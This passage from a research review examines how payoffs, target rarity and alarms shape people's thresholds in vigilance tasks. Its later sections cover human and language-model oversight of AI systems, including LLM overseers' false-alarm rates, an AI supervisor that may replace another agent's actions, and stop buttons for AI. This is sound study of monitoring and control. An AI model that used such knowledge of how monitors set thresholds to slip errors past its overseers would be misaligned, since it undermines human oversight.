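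Another solution is to use rewards or instructions to get observers to make more false alarms, as Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest. The psychologist Donald Norman had once given Jerison similar advice. Jerison replied that deliberately changing the false-alarm rate might remove the features that make a long watch a test of sustained attention.

The best-supported conclusion is that thresholds usually become stricter during a watch. Sensitivity probably also falls in some tasks, particularly fast ones that burden memory, but how much is uncertain.

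Observers may adopt a stricter threshold during a watch even if they are not tired, because they often begin by expecting too many targets and then learn how rare they are. An analysis of 30 studies that Klein and Feltmate discuss supports this learning as a major cause of the shift. Suppose the operator on the original drug line, who earns $10 per hit and loses $2 per false alarm, begins by expecting faults in 20 percent of periods. She should stop the line at a score of 58.9 or higher, which would catch 87 percent of faults. Once she learns that the true rate is 5 percent, she should wait for a score of 66.7, which would catch 63 percent. Her record would show a vigilance decrement even though she read every score with the same care, and paying her to concentrate would not restore the lost detections.

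### Payment during a watch and after it

If the threshold is the main cause of the decline, payoffs should counter it. In one experiment, 48 people watched a glowing panel for an hour and reported changes in its brightness. The groups differed in their payoffs and in the proportion of signals to non-signals. The proportion of signals affected both hits and false alarms, and people who saw fewer signals caught a smaller share of them as the hour went on. Payoffs affected only the false-alarm rate, and only where signals were more frequent. A large change in threshold should have changed the hit rate too, so the payoffs probably shifted thresholds only slightly, much as they do in short tasks.

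In *Monetary incentives and vigilance* (1964), Bergum and Lehr found that payment improved people's performance on a watch, but that once it ended, they did worse than a group who had never been paid. The paid group may have come to see watching as worth the effort only for money, or the end of the bonus may have felt like a punishment. An employer who tries a bonus for a month therefore needs the following month's results to judge whether it worked.

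The timing of the stakes also seems to matter. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016), participants watched photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a key for each city scene and hold back for mountains, which made up 10 percent of the scenes. They began with $18. In one version, each press for a mountain cost them 25 cents. In the other, pressing for a mountain outlined in green cost them the whole $18. They believed the outlined mountain could appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes that the researchers analysed. Participants couldn't protect their money by never pressing, because holding back for a mountain counted only if they had pressed for the city before it.

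Each row of the table describes a group of 17 or 18 people who did two ten-minute tasks.

| First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No money at stake | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

Changes of 0.03 or less were not statistically significant, so sensitivity held steady in all three groups that faced the large loss in their second task. It declined in one of the two groups that faced the large loss in their first task. The large loss therefore seems to prevent a decline most reliably in people who already know the task.

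Esterman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much people stand to gain by continuing to pay attention. With small losses, only $9 is still at stake halfway through and $1.80 in the last minute, but daydreaming is just as attractive as before. With one large loss, the full $18 remains at stake until the green outline appears. The same laboratory had earlier found that rewards spread evenly over the task raised overall performance but did not slow its decline.

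The main measures were d′ and the steadiness of response times, and both got worse over time in the small-loss version. These results are evidence about effort, but they do not show that a large penalty makes people report on less evidence.

Rewards can briefly increase attention to a task even when they are unrelated to it. In *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention*, Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues (2025) interrupted an attention task about every 20 seconds with an unrelated choice between two shapes. Participants won either two stars on the screen or nothing. In the first experiment, they were about 5 percentage points more accurate on the attention task's rare trials after a win than after no win. A later experiment found a similar improvement after unearned rewards. The stars did not make any answer in the attention task more valuable, so Trach and colleagues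 attribute the effect to a general rise in arousal or motivation. The effect lasted only seconds, so it is little help to an operator who waits hours for a fault.

### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did (cited in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

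The evidence for a change in threshold is much clearer in searches for rare targets than in long watches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. Thresholds were on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while sensitivity did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign that journals may have favoured striking results, so the true average is probably somewhat lower.

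Searchers who want to be right as often as possible should raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. A searcher with a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold misses 7 percent of targets when half of the images contain one, as Wolfe's participants did. If only 1 percent of images contain a target, the threshold that gives the most correct answers would make her miss 51 percent. People who miss 30 percent have therefore raised their threshold too little to maximize correct answers. Their threshold is too high only if misses are far worse than false alarms.

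Feedback after every trial makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to feedback teaching people how rare targets are, which is much the same explanation Kantner and colleagues gave for its effect on their patrols. Without feedback, people who sort single items into categories sometimes shift the other way and count milder cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. A monitor who learns the result of every decision may therefore behave quite differently from one who rarely does, even if both have the same payoffs.

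Searchers must also decide when to give up. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people who rarely find anything both demand more evidence before calling an object a target and stop looking sooner. Incentives can reduce misses by making people more willing to say "yes" or by getting them to put in the effort of a longer search, and only the first necessarily produces more false alarms.

Kunar and colleagues produced both effects without money. In one experiment, untrained volunteers searched mammograms, 4 percent of which contained a cancer. The researchers told some of them, falsely, that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers while most people missed 20 percent. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms. Their thresholds became more lenient and their d′ did not change, although they took longer to decide that an image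 was clear. When the researchers criticised another group for both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall reliably.

In a search for a letter T among Ls, volunteers who first signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer targets than those who did not. Their d′ was higher and their threshold did not differ significantly, so the pledge seems to have increased effort. The same pledge made no difference to the search for cancers, perhaps because volunteers already took that task seriously. Each group had only 20 people.

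Frequent practice with targets can also help. Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a long search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Planting targets is a related remedy, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that it mainly helps people find targets of the same kind as those planted.

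### Rewards for finding rare targets

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, tested the theory's implication that payoffs can cancel the effect of rarity. They asked people to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it appeared and what people gained or lost. In their "Airport" scheme, a miss lost more than a false alarm and a hit earned more than a correct rejection. People detected a smaller share of targets as targets became rarer, and larger rewards for detection restored their performance. Once the researchers allowed for how people perceived the rewards, a model that maximised expected reward accurately predicted detection at every target frequency and payoff.

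If such payoffs work only through the threshold, the increase in false alarms that comes with the extra detections is predictable. Suppose a searcher with a d′ of 3 checks 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a target. If misses and false alarms are penalized equally, her best threshold yields about 12 detections and 2 or 3 false alarms. If a miss is penalized 49 times as heavily as a false alarm, her best threshold is neutral and yields about 19 detections and 65 false alarms. An airport may well accept the added false alarms to find more targets, but it should expect longer queues.

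Other researchers have found that rewards had less effect. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for any of three household objects among eight items on a screen. Half of the screens contained none of the three. The most common object appeared on 35 percent of all screens, the next on 10 percent and the rarest on 5 percent. In one experiment, people earned 1 point for finding the most common object, 2 for the next and 7 for the rarest. In another, every correct answer earned 2 points. People had to answer within a second to score, and the points were tickets in a lottery with three £25 prizes.

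The odds of missing the rarest object were about 7.4 times the odds of missing the most common one under equal rewards, and about 3.8 times under unequal rewards. For example, if people missed the most common object 5 percent of the time, they would miss the rarest 28 percent of the time under equal rewards and 17 percent under unequal rewards. Unequal rewards roughly halved the ratio but did not remove the effect, even though the 7 points for the rarest object exactly offset its appearing one seventh as often as the most common.

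A general willingness to answer "present" is unlikely to explain the improvement. In the experiment with unequal rewards, a correct "present" earned an average of 1.8 points, while a correct "absent" earned 1, 2 or 7 points at random, an average of about 3.3. Compared with equal rewards, these payoffs favoured saying "absent". Based on the figures, people also appear to have missed the most common object slightly more often when it was worth only 1 point. They probably either looked harder for the valuable object and less hard for the common one, or accepted weaker evidence for the valuable object alone.

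The difference calls for caution because it comes from an exploratory comparison between two separate groups of 36 volunteers. The stakes may also have been too low, since 7 points were worth only about two pence if each experiment had its own lottery. The "Airport" scheme also penalised misses, whereas Hadjipanayi and colleagues only withheld the reward.

They suggest that employers could use unequal rewards during training, since earlier research has found that objects once associated with money keep attracting attention after the money stops. This seems to contradict the 1964 result, but people might keep a learned habit of noticing guns after a bonus ends even if they lose the willingness to keep looking for them.

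### Months of waiting for one fault

The rarest target in that experiment appeared on one screen in twenty. Caruso and colleagues found few studies with targets in fewer than 1 percent of trials, but an operator may wait months for a single serious fault. Suppose such a fault occurs on the drug line in one of every 4,000 ten-minute periods, or about once in four months of full-time work. Missing it costs $10 million, and a needless stop still costs $1,000. With the original sensors, the best threshold for the employer is a score of 55.4. The operator would then have a 93 percent chance of catching the fault, but she would stop the line needlessly about 1,180 times while waiting for it.

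No participant in an hour-long experiment has to make so many needless stops over such a long period before making a correct one. Each needless stop would annoy the operator's colleagues and give her another reason to think that the next high score is harmless. The better sensors would cut the needless stops to about 470, which would probably make her more willing to press the button than a larger bonus would.

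Money is also less effective at sustaining attention over months than over minutes. Esterman and colleagues' participants knew that the moment when they could lose $18 would come within a few minutes. The operator's chance of meeting the serious fault in any 12 minutes is about 1 in 3,300, so a reward would have to be enormous to make those minutes worth her effort. A break can restore her concentration, as it did for Mackworth's observers, and she starts every shift rested, but rest doesn't change what she has learned about how rare faults are.

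Doctors who read mammograms are closer to this situation, and they care about the result whether or not anyone pays them for it. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the vigilance decrement may not occur in clinical mammogram reading. But Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe a study in which expert readers in a working clinic missed many more cancers when cancers were rare than when they were common. Caring about the outcome may keep readers attentive, but it does not stop them from learning to expect no cancer when cases are rare.

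## Experiments with people supervising alarms and AI systems

People monitoring a system that may go months without a fault usually have an alarm to help them. Smoke detectors, patient monitors and collision warnings all sound when a measurement crosses a limit. Operators then have two sources of evidence, the alarm and their own observations.

Suppose the drug factory installs a camera that checks how full the vials are. The camera gives an alert in 84 percent of faulty periods and 16 percent of normal ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the sensors behind the score on the screen. An alert in a normal period is a false alert. It becomes a false alarm only if the operator acts on it and stops the line needlessly.

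### Two thresholds instead of one

A person with such an alarm should use two thresholds for her own evidence, a lenient one when the alarm sounds and a strict one when it is silent, as Douer and Meyer (2018) explain in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The formula is the earlier one for β*, except that the probability of a fault now depends on the alarm. Writing A for what the alarm does (sound or stay silent),

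$$\beta^*_A = \frac{P(\text{no fault}\mid A)}{P(\text{fault}\mid A)} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}} - V_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} - V_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Faults occur in 5 percent of periods. The probability of a fault rises to 22 percent when the camera's alarm sounds and falls to 1 percent when it is silent. An operator who earns $10 per hit and loses $2 per false alarm should therefore stop the line at a score of 58.3 or higher when the alarm sounds, and at 75.0 or higher when it is silent. Without the camera, her best threshold is 66.7.

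The table compares several ways of using the alarm over 1,000 periods, 50 of them faulty.

| What the operator does | Hits | False alarms | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the alarm | 32 | 45 | $224 |
| Stops whenever it sounds, and only then | 42 | 151 | $119 |
| Tosses a coin when she and the alarm disagree | 37 | 98 | $172 |
| Moves her threshold half as far as she should | 36 | 31 | $301 |
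| Uses the two best thresholds | 39 | 35 | $323 |

Obeying every alert earns her less than ignoring the alarm, because about four in five alerts are false. Moving her threshold only halfway to the best setting still gives her more than three quarters of the possible gain, which is another case of a flat maximum.

An operator who sees only the alarm should stop the line when the probability of a fault, given the alarm, exceeds her stopping probability. Her stopping probability is 17 percent at a $2 deduction, low enough that she should obey every alarm, but 23 percent at $3, high enough that she should obey none. A small change in pay can therefore switch her from obeying every alarm to ignoring them all, whereas it would make an operator who can read a score only a little stricter.

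### People who set the alarm themselves

Many devices let the user choose the threshold at which an alarm sounds. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested how well people choose it. They asked 72 industrial engineering students to run a simulated production line. Students pressed "stop" or "continue" based only on a light that turned red for a suspected fault and green otherwise. They set the light's threshold with a slider and could move it after every ten products.

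The students always knew the payoffs and the fault rate, which was 15 or 85 percent. Correct decisions earned nothing. In some batches, students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed. Points determined a cash reward of up to about $7.

One group saw no further information. A second group also saw the light's *diagnostic values* for each slider position, meaning how often it would turn red for a faulty product and for a sound one. A third saw its *predictive values*, meaning how likely a fault was after a red light and how likely a sound product was after a green one. Only the predictive values depend on how common faults are.

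In a second experiment, 57 students started from one combination of fault rate and payoffs. The researchers then changed either the fault rate or the payoffs, with each change sized to require the same slider move. The table shows how far the average student moved the threshold as a share of the best adjustment, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Experiment and information shown | Adjustment for payoffs | Adjustment for fault rate |
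|---|---|---|
| First, diagnostic values | 43% | 34% |
| First, predictive values | 10% | 105% |
| Second, diagnostic values | 35% | 33% |
| Second, predictive values | 35% | 113% |

Seeing predictive values almost eliminated students' under-adjustment to the fault rate but did not reduce their under-adjustment to the payoffs. The averages for the first experiment also imply that students who saw no extra information made only about a quarter of the adjustment needed for either.

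The students' accounts help explain the pattern. Many said they looked for a setting at which one of the two probabilities on the screen was about 95 percent and the other about 85 percent. When the screen showed predictive values, this approach happened to produce nearly the right response to the fault rate, but it ignored the costs of errors. When 15 percent of products were faulty and misses cost more than false alarms, the best setting would have made the red light correct only about 72 percent of the time. Students chose a setting that made the light correct 82 percent of the time but missed more faults than the best setting would have.

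Students in the first experiment lost an average of 8.7 points per product with predictive values, 9.9 with diagnostic values and 11.8 with neither. The researchers' figures for the light imply a d′ of about 2.5. Students who set such a light correctly and always followed it would have lost about 5 points per product. With the average settings of the predictive-values group, they would have lost only half a point more. Most of that group's avoidable loss must therefore have come from settings that varied widely around the average and from decisions against the light. Students followed the light about 90 to 95 percent of the time, although they had no other evidence and so should always have followed it. They disobeyed red lights more often when faults were rare.

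Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues in which people moved an adjustable threshold in the wrong direction about 30 percent of the time. These participants still performed almost as well as people whose device set the best threshold automatically.

### Obeying an alarm and trusting its silence

Researchers distinguish two ways of following an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when it sounds, and *reliance* is taking no action when it is silent. An operator can do one much more than the other. If she has seen many false alerts but no missed faults, she may ignore the alarm when it sounds but still trust its silence enough to turn her attention elsewhere.

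Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured compliance and reliance by how far an alarm's signal moved a student's threshold for calling a product faulty. Eighty students judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with a red or green signal from the alarm. Half of the products were faulty. Each correct decision earned ten points and each error lost ten, and the points were tickets in a cash lottery. Compliance was how far the threshold fell, in standard deviations, when the signal was red, and reliance was how far it rose when the signal was green.

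Working alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. Half then got an alarm with a d′ of 2.6, and the other half got one with a d′ of 1.05. In each group, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right. The values in the best-shift column come from the two-threshold rule, on the assumption that student and alarm err independently.

| Alarm's d′ | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Best shift for each | d′ of student and alarm together |
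|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2.6 | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.05 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.05 | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students moved their threshold too little in three cases out of four, but with feedback they moved it almost exactly as far as they should have. Even with feedback, they did worse than the better alarm would have done alone, and the weaker alarm made people perform worse than they had without help. Consistently applying two well-placed thresholds should have given a joint d′ of about 2.8 with the better alarm and 2.0 with the weaker one.

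A likely explanation is that people do not use two thresholds. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) warn in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that any tendency to agree with an alarm will look like a pair of thresholds in the data. If a student obeyed the better alarm on a random half of the trials and ignored it on the other half, her threshold would appear to shift by about 0.8, and her joint d′ would be about 2.1. Both figures are close to what Wiczorek and Meyer measured in the group without feedback.

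Earlier experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review also found that people shift in the right direction but too little. In their own experiments, people judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. Of seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgments, the two least efficient came closest to people's actual performance. Showing people how strong the aid's evidence was, as well as its answer, made little difference. Participants in the first experiment got a flat 10 Australian dollars, so they had no financial reason to look for a better method.

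Wiczorek and Meyer had expected overconfidence to explain why people neglect good alarms, but students' confidence in their own judgment did not predict how they used the alarm. Trust in the alarm after training modestly predicted reliance (a correlation of 0.31) but not compliance. The researchers suggest that people treat the alarm as a teammate, giving some weight to a poor one out of something like courtesy and feeling that they should contribute even when a good one would do better without them. If so, an employer would have to tell operators when the decision is theirs and when it is not, because paying more for accuracy would not correct the problem.

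### The cry-wolf effect

Engineers usually set alarms to sound at the slightest deviation, because a missed fault does much more harm than a false alert. As a result, most alerts in many workplaces are false, and operators respond to alerts more slowly and less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. According to earlier work cited in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), false alerts may also damage trust more than missed faults do, through a separate process.

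Some of this neglect is the best response to the payoffs. If faults on the drug line became ten times rarer, only 2.6 percent of the camera's alerts would be genuine. The operator's best threshold after an alert would rise from 58.3 to 70.1, and she would be right to disregard about half of the genuine alerts and nearly all of the false ones. She would be responding correctly to her pay, though a manager who saw her ignore a genuine alert could call it complacency. The cry-wolf effect is an error of judgment only when people discount alarms more than the fault rate and payoffs justify, and few records of ignored alarms contain enough information to show whether they did.

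Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, varied an alarm's rate of false alerts while keeping its sensitivity the same (a d′ of 2). Seventy people searched sonar images for naval mines, and the system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. In one block, it produced false alerts in 12 percent of the images without a mine and missed 22 percent of the mines. In another, it produced false alerts in 24 percent and missed 10 percent. Half of the participants were told which setting was in use.

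Doubling the false alerts did not make people less willing to report a mine. Those who didn't know the setting became slightly more willing, and those who knew it hardly changed. Trust did not differ between the two settings, although people who knew the setting trusted the system more in both. The system did not make participants more accurate. They were right 84 percent of the time in their second block without it, and 81 or 82 percent with it.

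This is a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because half of the images contained a mine. Even at the higher false-alert rate, 79 percent of alerts were genuine. On a real seabed, where mines are scarce, almost all of the same system's alerts would be false. The experiment does show that the false-alert rate alone doesn't determine how people respond. In practice, people experience the share of alerts that are false, which depends on how common mines are.

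### Noticing that an automated system has got worse

An alarm concerns one product or one moment, but a monitor may also have to decide whether the automated system itself is still good enough to run. Each error is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a system that is working properly also makes errors.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people worked with an automated inspector that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. Participants first learned the inspector's accuracy, either 75 or 90 percent, over 60 to 100 training trials. Over the next 100 trials, they checked its individual decisions and watched for a lasting decline in accuracy, with no alert to warn them. Its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower than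 in training. Participants pressed a "Failure" button as soon as they judged that the inspector had got worse. Each participant completed 12 scenarios.

The table gives the probability that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end of the 100 trials, calculated from the curves that Tan and colleagues fitted.

| Change in the inspector's accuracy | Started at 75% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
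| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points lower | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points lower | 91% | 94% |

People were slow to report declines. After 20 trials, only about one in seven had reported even the larger decline. After 100 trials, people had an even chance of reporting a decline of 2.5 points if the inspector had started at 75 percent, and one of 4.6 points if it had started at 90 percent.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record makes people stricter about reporting a decline, so that they attribute the first few errors to chance. The fitted figures support this. They can also be used to separate threshold from sensitivity, if a report after a 5-point decline counts as a hit and a report after no decline counts as a false alarm. For the inspector that started at 75 percent, the typical participant has a d′ of about 1.0 and a neutral threshold. For the one that started at 90 percent, d′ is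 about 1.5 and the threshold is 0.6 standard deviations on the strict side. The higher sensitivity is expected, because five extra errors stand out more against the usual 10 than against the usual 25. Someone who kept a perfect count of the errors would have had a d′ of about 1.1 and 1.5 respectively, so the typical participant could have done little better by paying closer attention.

Participants varied widely in how readily they reported. With the 75 percent inspector and no decline, a person one standard deviation readier than average to report would press the button in 75 percent of scenarios, and a person one standard deviation more reluctant than average would press it in 6 percent. The experimenters varied the inspector's accuracy and the kind of error it made, but not what a correct or needless report was worth, so the study can't show whether payoffs would have narrowed these differences.

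A drop in accuracy is harder to notice when the system is more accurate. A fall from 99.9 to 99.8 percent doubles the number of errors, but even someone who counted every error correctly would have to watch about 3,400 decisions before the change was as clear as the fall from 90 to 85 percent was after 100 decisions. Few people keep count for that long, which is a reason to have software count the errors and let the operator decide how to respond.

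### How experiments with AI advice pay people

Unlike an alarm, which only gives a warning, many AI systems give a complete answer, and the person decides whether to accept it. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use such advice, but most provide little evidence about incentives because the researchers chose how to pay participants based on convenience.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 that described any pay, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus, and nearly all of the rest offered only a base payment. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb and did not explain them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, is a typical recent example. Participants were paid $6 to make decisions over 160 rounds, plus a possible $6 bonus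 that depended on one decision drawn at random.

A flat payment gives participants no financial reason to check an AI's answer. When they accept a wrong answer, a reader cannot tell whether they trusted the AI too much or wanted to finish. Kaur and colleagues similarly argue that participants paid a few dollars to play a judge or a doctor may respond to the money rather than to the imagined defendant or patient.

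### Why ordinary pay encourages overreliance

A bonus for correct answers does not remove the problem. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. A correct final answer earns her R, a wrong one loses her L, and working out her own costs her effort worth e. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and she would be right with probability P_H, accepting pays at least as well as working whenever

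$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{e}{R+L}.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and she would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort. The last term is then 1/6, so she should accept the AI's answer even when she would be up to 17 percentage points more accurate herself. She knows how good the AI is and reasons correctly, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her. Higher stakes shrink the gap, but it closes only if she doesn't mind the effort at all. This is closely related to the earlier result that reliable AI makes checking expensive to sustain.

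Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. The bonus exactly cancels the distortion when it equals e/P_H, where e is the effort of working out the answer, valued in money, and P_H is the person's chance of being right. Someone who would be right 80 percent of the time and values her effort at one penny therefore needs a bonus of 1.25 pence. A smaller bonus leaves her too ready to accept the AI's answer, and a larger one makes her work on cases she should leave to the AI.

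The experiment tested the idea on 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or picked one themselves. The AI was better than people on ten photographs, worse on ten, and about equal on ten. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 on top of a £1 fee.

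| Group | Pay per correct answer | Bonus for a correct answer of one's own | AI answers accepted | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pay | 6p | None | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI was less confident | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answers. The flat bonus did this on all the photographs, including those the AI classified better than people did. The targeted bonus mostly affected the photographs it applied to. People in that group accepted 10 percent of the AI's answers when they were offered a bonus for their own and 45 percent when they weren't. On the photographs that people classified better than the AI, accuracy was 50 percent under the usual pay, 57 percent with the targeted bonus and 48 percent with the flat one.

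Some participants collected the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to answer for themselves and then entering the AI's answer. In the flat-bonus group, 45 percent of responses fit this pattern, compared with 17 percent under the usual pay and 32 percent with the targeted bonus. These figures overstate the cheating, since anyone who honestly works out an answer the AI got right will also match it, and people with a bonus did more of the work themselves. But several participants described the trick. One wrote that when the AI backed up an answer they were already fairly sure of, they would "take the additional bonus payment." An employer who pays a monitor for every override would have the same problem as one who pays for every stop.

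There is strong evidence that the targeted bonus changed behaviour, but only weak evidence that it improved accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With two groups of 60, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, far short of significance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.0, probably because their weighting scheme in effect counted each participant many times. By the normal calculation, the 7-point improvement on photographs where people were better is also uncertain.

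Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a heavier mental load. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of photographs gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with the usual pay and 17.0 with the flat bonus. An employer with a long queue might therefore prefer the flat bonus, even though it produced more overreliance than the targeted one.

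The experiment shows that pay can make people check more. But all wrong answers earned nothing in all three groups, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond if overlooking an AI's error cost them ten times as much as overruling it needlessly.

### Language models as overseers

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, and these overseers have thresholds too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how much detail the models saw about the steps behind each recommendation. The models wrongly rejected 39 percent of the correct recommendations when they saw no account of the steps and 60 percent when they saw a detailed one. They caught at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations either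 way, so the extra detail moved their threshold and left their sensitivity about the same. The effect varied widely, with one model's false alarm rate rising from 58 to 96 percent while the rates of two earlier versions of Claude Opus barely changed. When each piece of evidence was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described, false alarms fell sharply but still rose with detail in the three susceptible models. The evidence against every bad recommendation was clearly visible, so the near-perfect hit rate may not carry over to hidden errors. Chen and colleagues, who did not tell the models how to weigh the two kinds of error, calculate from these figures that the detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

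### Paying people to stop an AI system

No published experiment appears to have paid people for correctly shutting down an AI system and fined them for shutting it down needlessly. Botzer and colleagues penalized students for both kinds of error in a task that involved pressing "stop", but the students were following a light rather than judging an AI system. Tan and colleagues had participants judge an automated system but report no penalty for either error.

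In studies closer to present-day AI, participants are mostly paid for their time. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people who already had the solution to a brain teaser read through a solver's reasoning and could pause it to offer help. They earned $12 an hour whether they stepped in wisely, needlessly or not at all. Participants in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), who rated the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, were also paid by the hour. *Confirmation bias* (2025) comes closer to rewarding good oversight. Some participants could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their way of checking another AI became at least 10 percent more accurate. This payment depended on overall accuracy, so a participant who missed errors could earn as much as one who flagged too many.

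The instructions that best match the missing experiment come from *ReplayRCA* (2026), in which an AI supervisor watches another AI agent do simulated office work. Before each action that the agent can't undo, the supervisor can allow the action or replace it, but it can replace only one action per run. The supervisor is told that breaking the work of an agent that would have succeeded "counts against you", and that letting an agent make a mistake does too. It isn't told the relative weight of the two errors, so it has to guess, even though its best threshold for stepping in depends on that ratio.

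People who monitor real systems are often in the same position. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the EU's requirement for a stop button does not specify what happens if someone presses it wrongly. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption is costly and restarting takes time, and recommends a button that only suspends the system temporarily. Whether people would still hesitate if a needless stop had almost no consequences for them is an open question, which Tan and colleagues' task could answer with few changes. An experimenter could pay for each correct press of "Failure", fine each needless one, and vary the ratio of payment to fine between scenarios. Giving some participants a brief pause and others a full shutdown, with the same fine, would then separate the effect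 of the disruption from a general reluctance to stop.

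## Evidence from institutions and deployed systems

Institutions sometimes change the consequences of one kind of error without changing the monitor's task. Professional tennis did this in 2006, when players gained the right to have an official's call corrected immediately, in front of the crowd.

### Tennis officials under review

A tennis official is a monitor who can stop play by calling a ball "out". A wrong "out" call is a false alarm, and a wrong "in" call, which lets the rally continue, is a miss. Under the new system, players could challenge calls they disagreed with. Hawk-Eye, a set of linked cameras with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and this result replaced the official's call. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when the official was right.

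If the official let a rally continue after a ball had landed out, reversing that decision usually settles who won the point. But if the official stopped play on a good ball, the rally can't resume. The chair umpire then has to judge whether the stopped player could have returned the ball, which can start a new argument, and either award the point or order a replay.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' original calls in 109 men's tennis matches without review and 589 with it. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could judge calls from both periods by the same standard, including calls that nobody challenged. They inferred the original calls from how each point continued and checked this method against video.

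The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent, among balls that landed up to 20 mm out. The rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, a change that is not statistically significant by itself. But when Almog and colleagues compared the first 20 mm outside the line with the first 40 mm inside it, the changes in the error rate differed by a statistically significant 14.5 points.

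The next table covers all balls within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between the matches.

| Wrong calls per 100 balls | "In" (miss) | "Out" (false alarm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Review, first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

After adjustment, total errors on first calls fell by 1.1 points, which is not significant. The possibility of being corrected by a machine therefore doesn't seem to have made officials careless, though the kinds of errors they made did change.

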